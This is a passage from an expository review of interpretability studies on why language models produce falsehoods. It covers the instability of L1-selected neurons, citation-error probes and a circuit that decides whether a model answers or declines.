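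The neurons themselves were much less stable. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method left out. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, only 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets.

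Much of this comes from the L1 penalty that keeps the selection small, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The table compares the L1 penalty for three ways of dividing that weight with the L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights.

| Weights on the two neurons | Total weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
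|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three classifiers make identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so nothing in the data favours one neuron over the other. Real neurons are never perfectly correlated, so one may predict errors slightly better in a particular sample. The L1 penalty then tends to give that neuron all the weight and drop the other, and a different sample can reverse the choice. The L2 penalty favours splitting the weight evenly. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with the L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were still among the top-ranked.

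An accurate classifier can give a misleading picture of where a signal is located. The selected neurons belong to larger groups that carry similar information, so turning them off may leave the rest of each group working.

Suppressing the neurons also lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, though accuracy should have risen if the neurons caused wrong answers. Doubling their activity gave 49.0 percent, and intervening on random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2. Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drop after suppression as support for a causal role. The drop shows that the neurons affect the output, but not that they produce falsehoods.

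The result doesn't refute the over-compliance account either. Cavus and colleagues did not measure compliance, and they graded refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined more often would score lower. They also fixed the strength of the L1 penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues chose theirs partly so that suppressing the neurons would preserve performance on TriviaQA.

### Different signals within one kind of falsehood

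Combining the two penalties and keeping only neurons that recur across many samples makes the selection less arbitrary. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, did this for academic references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced from memory. They looked separately at errors in the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a document's permanent identifier), and found 30 to 224 stable neurons for each field.

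Probes trained on the hidden states detected errors in their own citation field with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. So errors that a user would all call made-up citations may lack a common signature. But each probe read only the tokens of its own field, and years differ greatly from authors' names as text. A probe might learn which names or years tend to be wrong without detecting anything about how the model produced them.

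Turning off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76 to 83 percent, and turning off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 18 to 24 percent. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain is only six or seven references. The effects also spread between fields. Turning off the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6 points, and making them four times as active ruined accuracy in every field and left no correct author lists. Different probes and neurons for each field therefore don't amount to separate mechanisms.

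### Producing an answer and getting it wrong

Different kinds of falsehood could share only a last step, in which the model answers instead of declining or objecting. That would be enough to explain the results that favour a shared failure.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this step in ten chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need a document the researchers had removed. Just before the model began its reply, they calculated

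Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer rather than decline, and the sign of Δ matched the full reply 97.6 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then gave every attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The components that mattered made up a median of 5 percent of each model. Those that favoured declining tended to act later than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to reverse the outcome.

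Strengthening either group of components mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. Strengthening those that favoured declining to answer reduced the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 percent, but raised the rate of refusing answerable ones from 32 to 42 percent. Strengthening the other group had the opposite effect.

The labels for the two groups are less clear than they sound, because removing the components that favoured answering also made models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them disrupts that ability as well as the tendency to answer.

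This is good evidence that several kinds of unanswerable question involve the same answering step. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, a group that includes most stale answers and misconceptions. A simplified example shows why the step might matter less for those. Suppose a model answers only when the support for its leading candidate answer exceeds some threshold.

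| Question | Leading candidate | Support | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Chess (invented) | 0.3 | Answers | Declines | Declines |
| Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony | Rod Steiger (correct) | 0.6 | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| PSG's coach in 2026 | Tuchel (stale) | 0.8 | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball (correct) | 0.9 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

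Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes only the invented answer. A threshold high enough to remove the stale one also makes the model withhold a correct answer. All four answers use the same last step, but that step didn't make "Tuchel" wrong. The close match between MLP contributions to stale and invented answers may reflect a shared step of this kind.

Removing a shared origin of error, by contrast, should make several kinds of falsehood less common while leaving correct answers intact, including those with no more support than the false ones. No experiment on these neurons has shown this. Gao and colleagues changed several forms of compliance but did not test stale answers or uncorrected misconceptions.

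Over-compliance is a plausible cause when a model abandons an answer under pressure from a user. It explains much less when the false answer is the only one the model has learned. A model that had learned "Sydney" would give that answer even to a user who had expressed no opinion, and making it more willing to contradict people would only lead it to defend the mistake.
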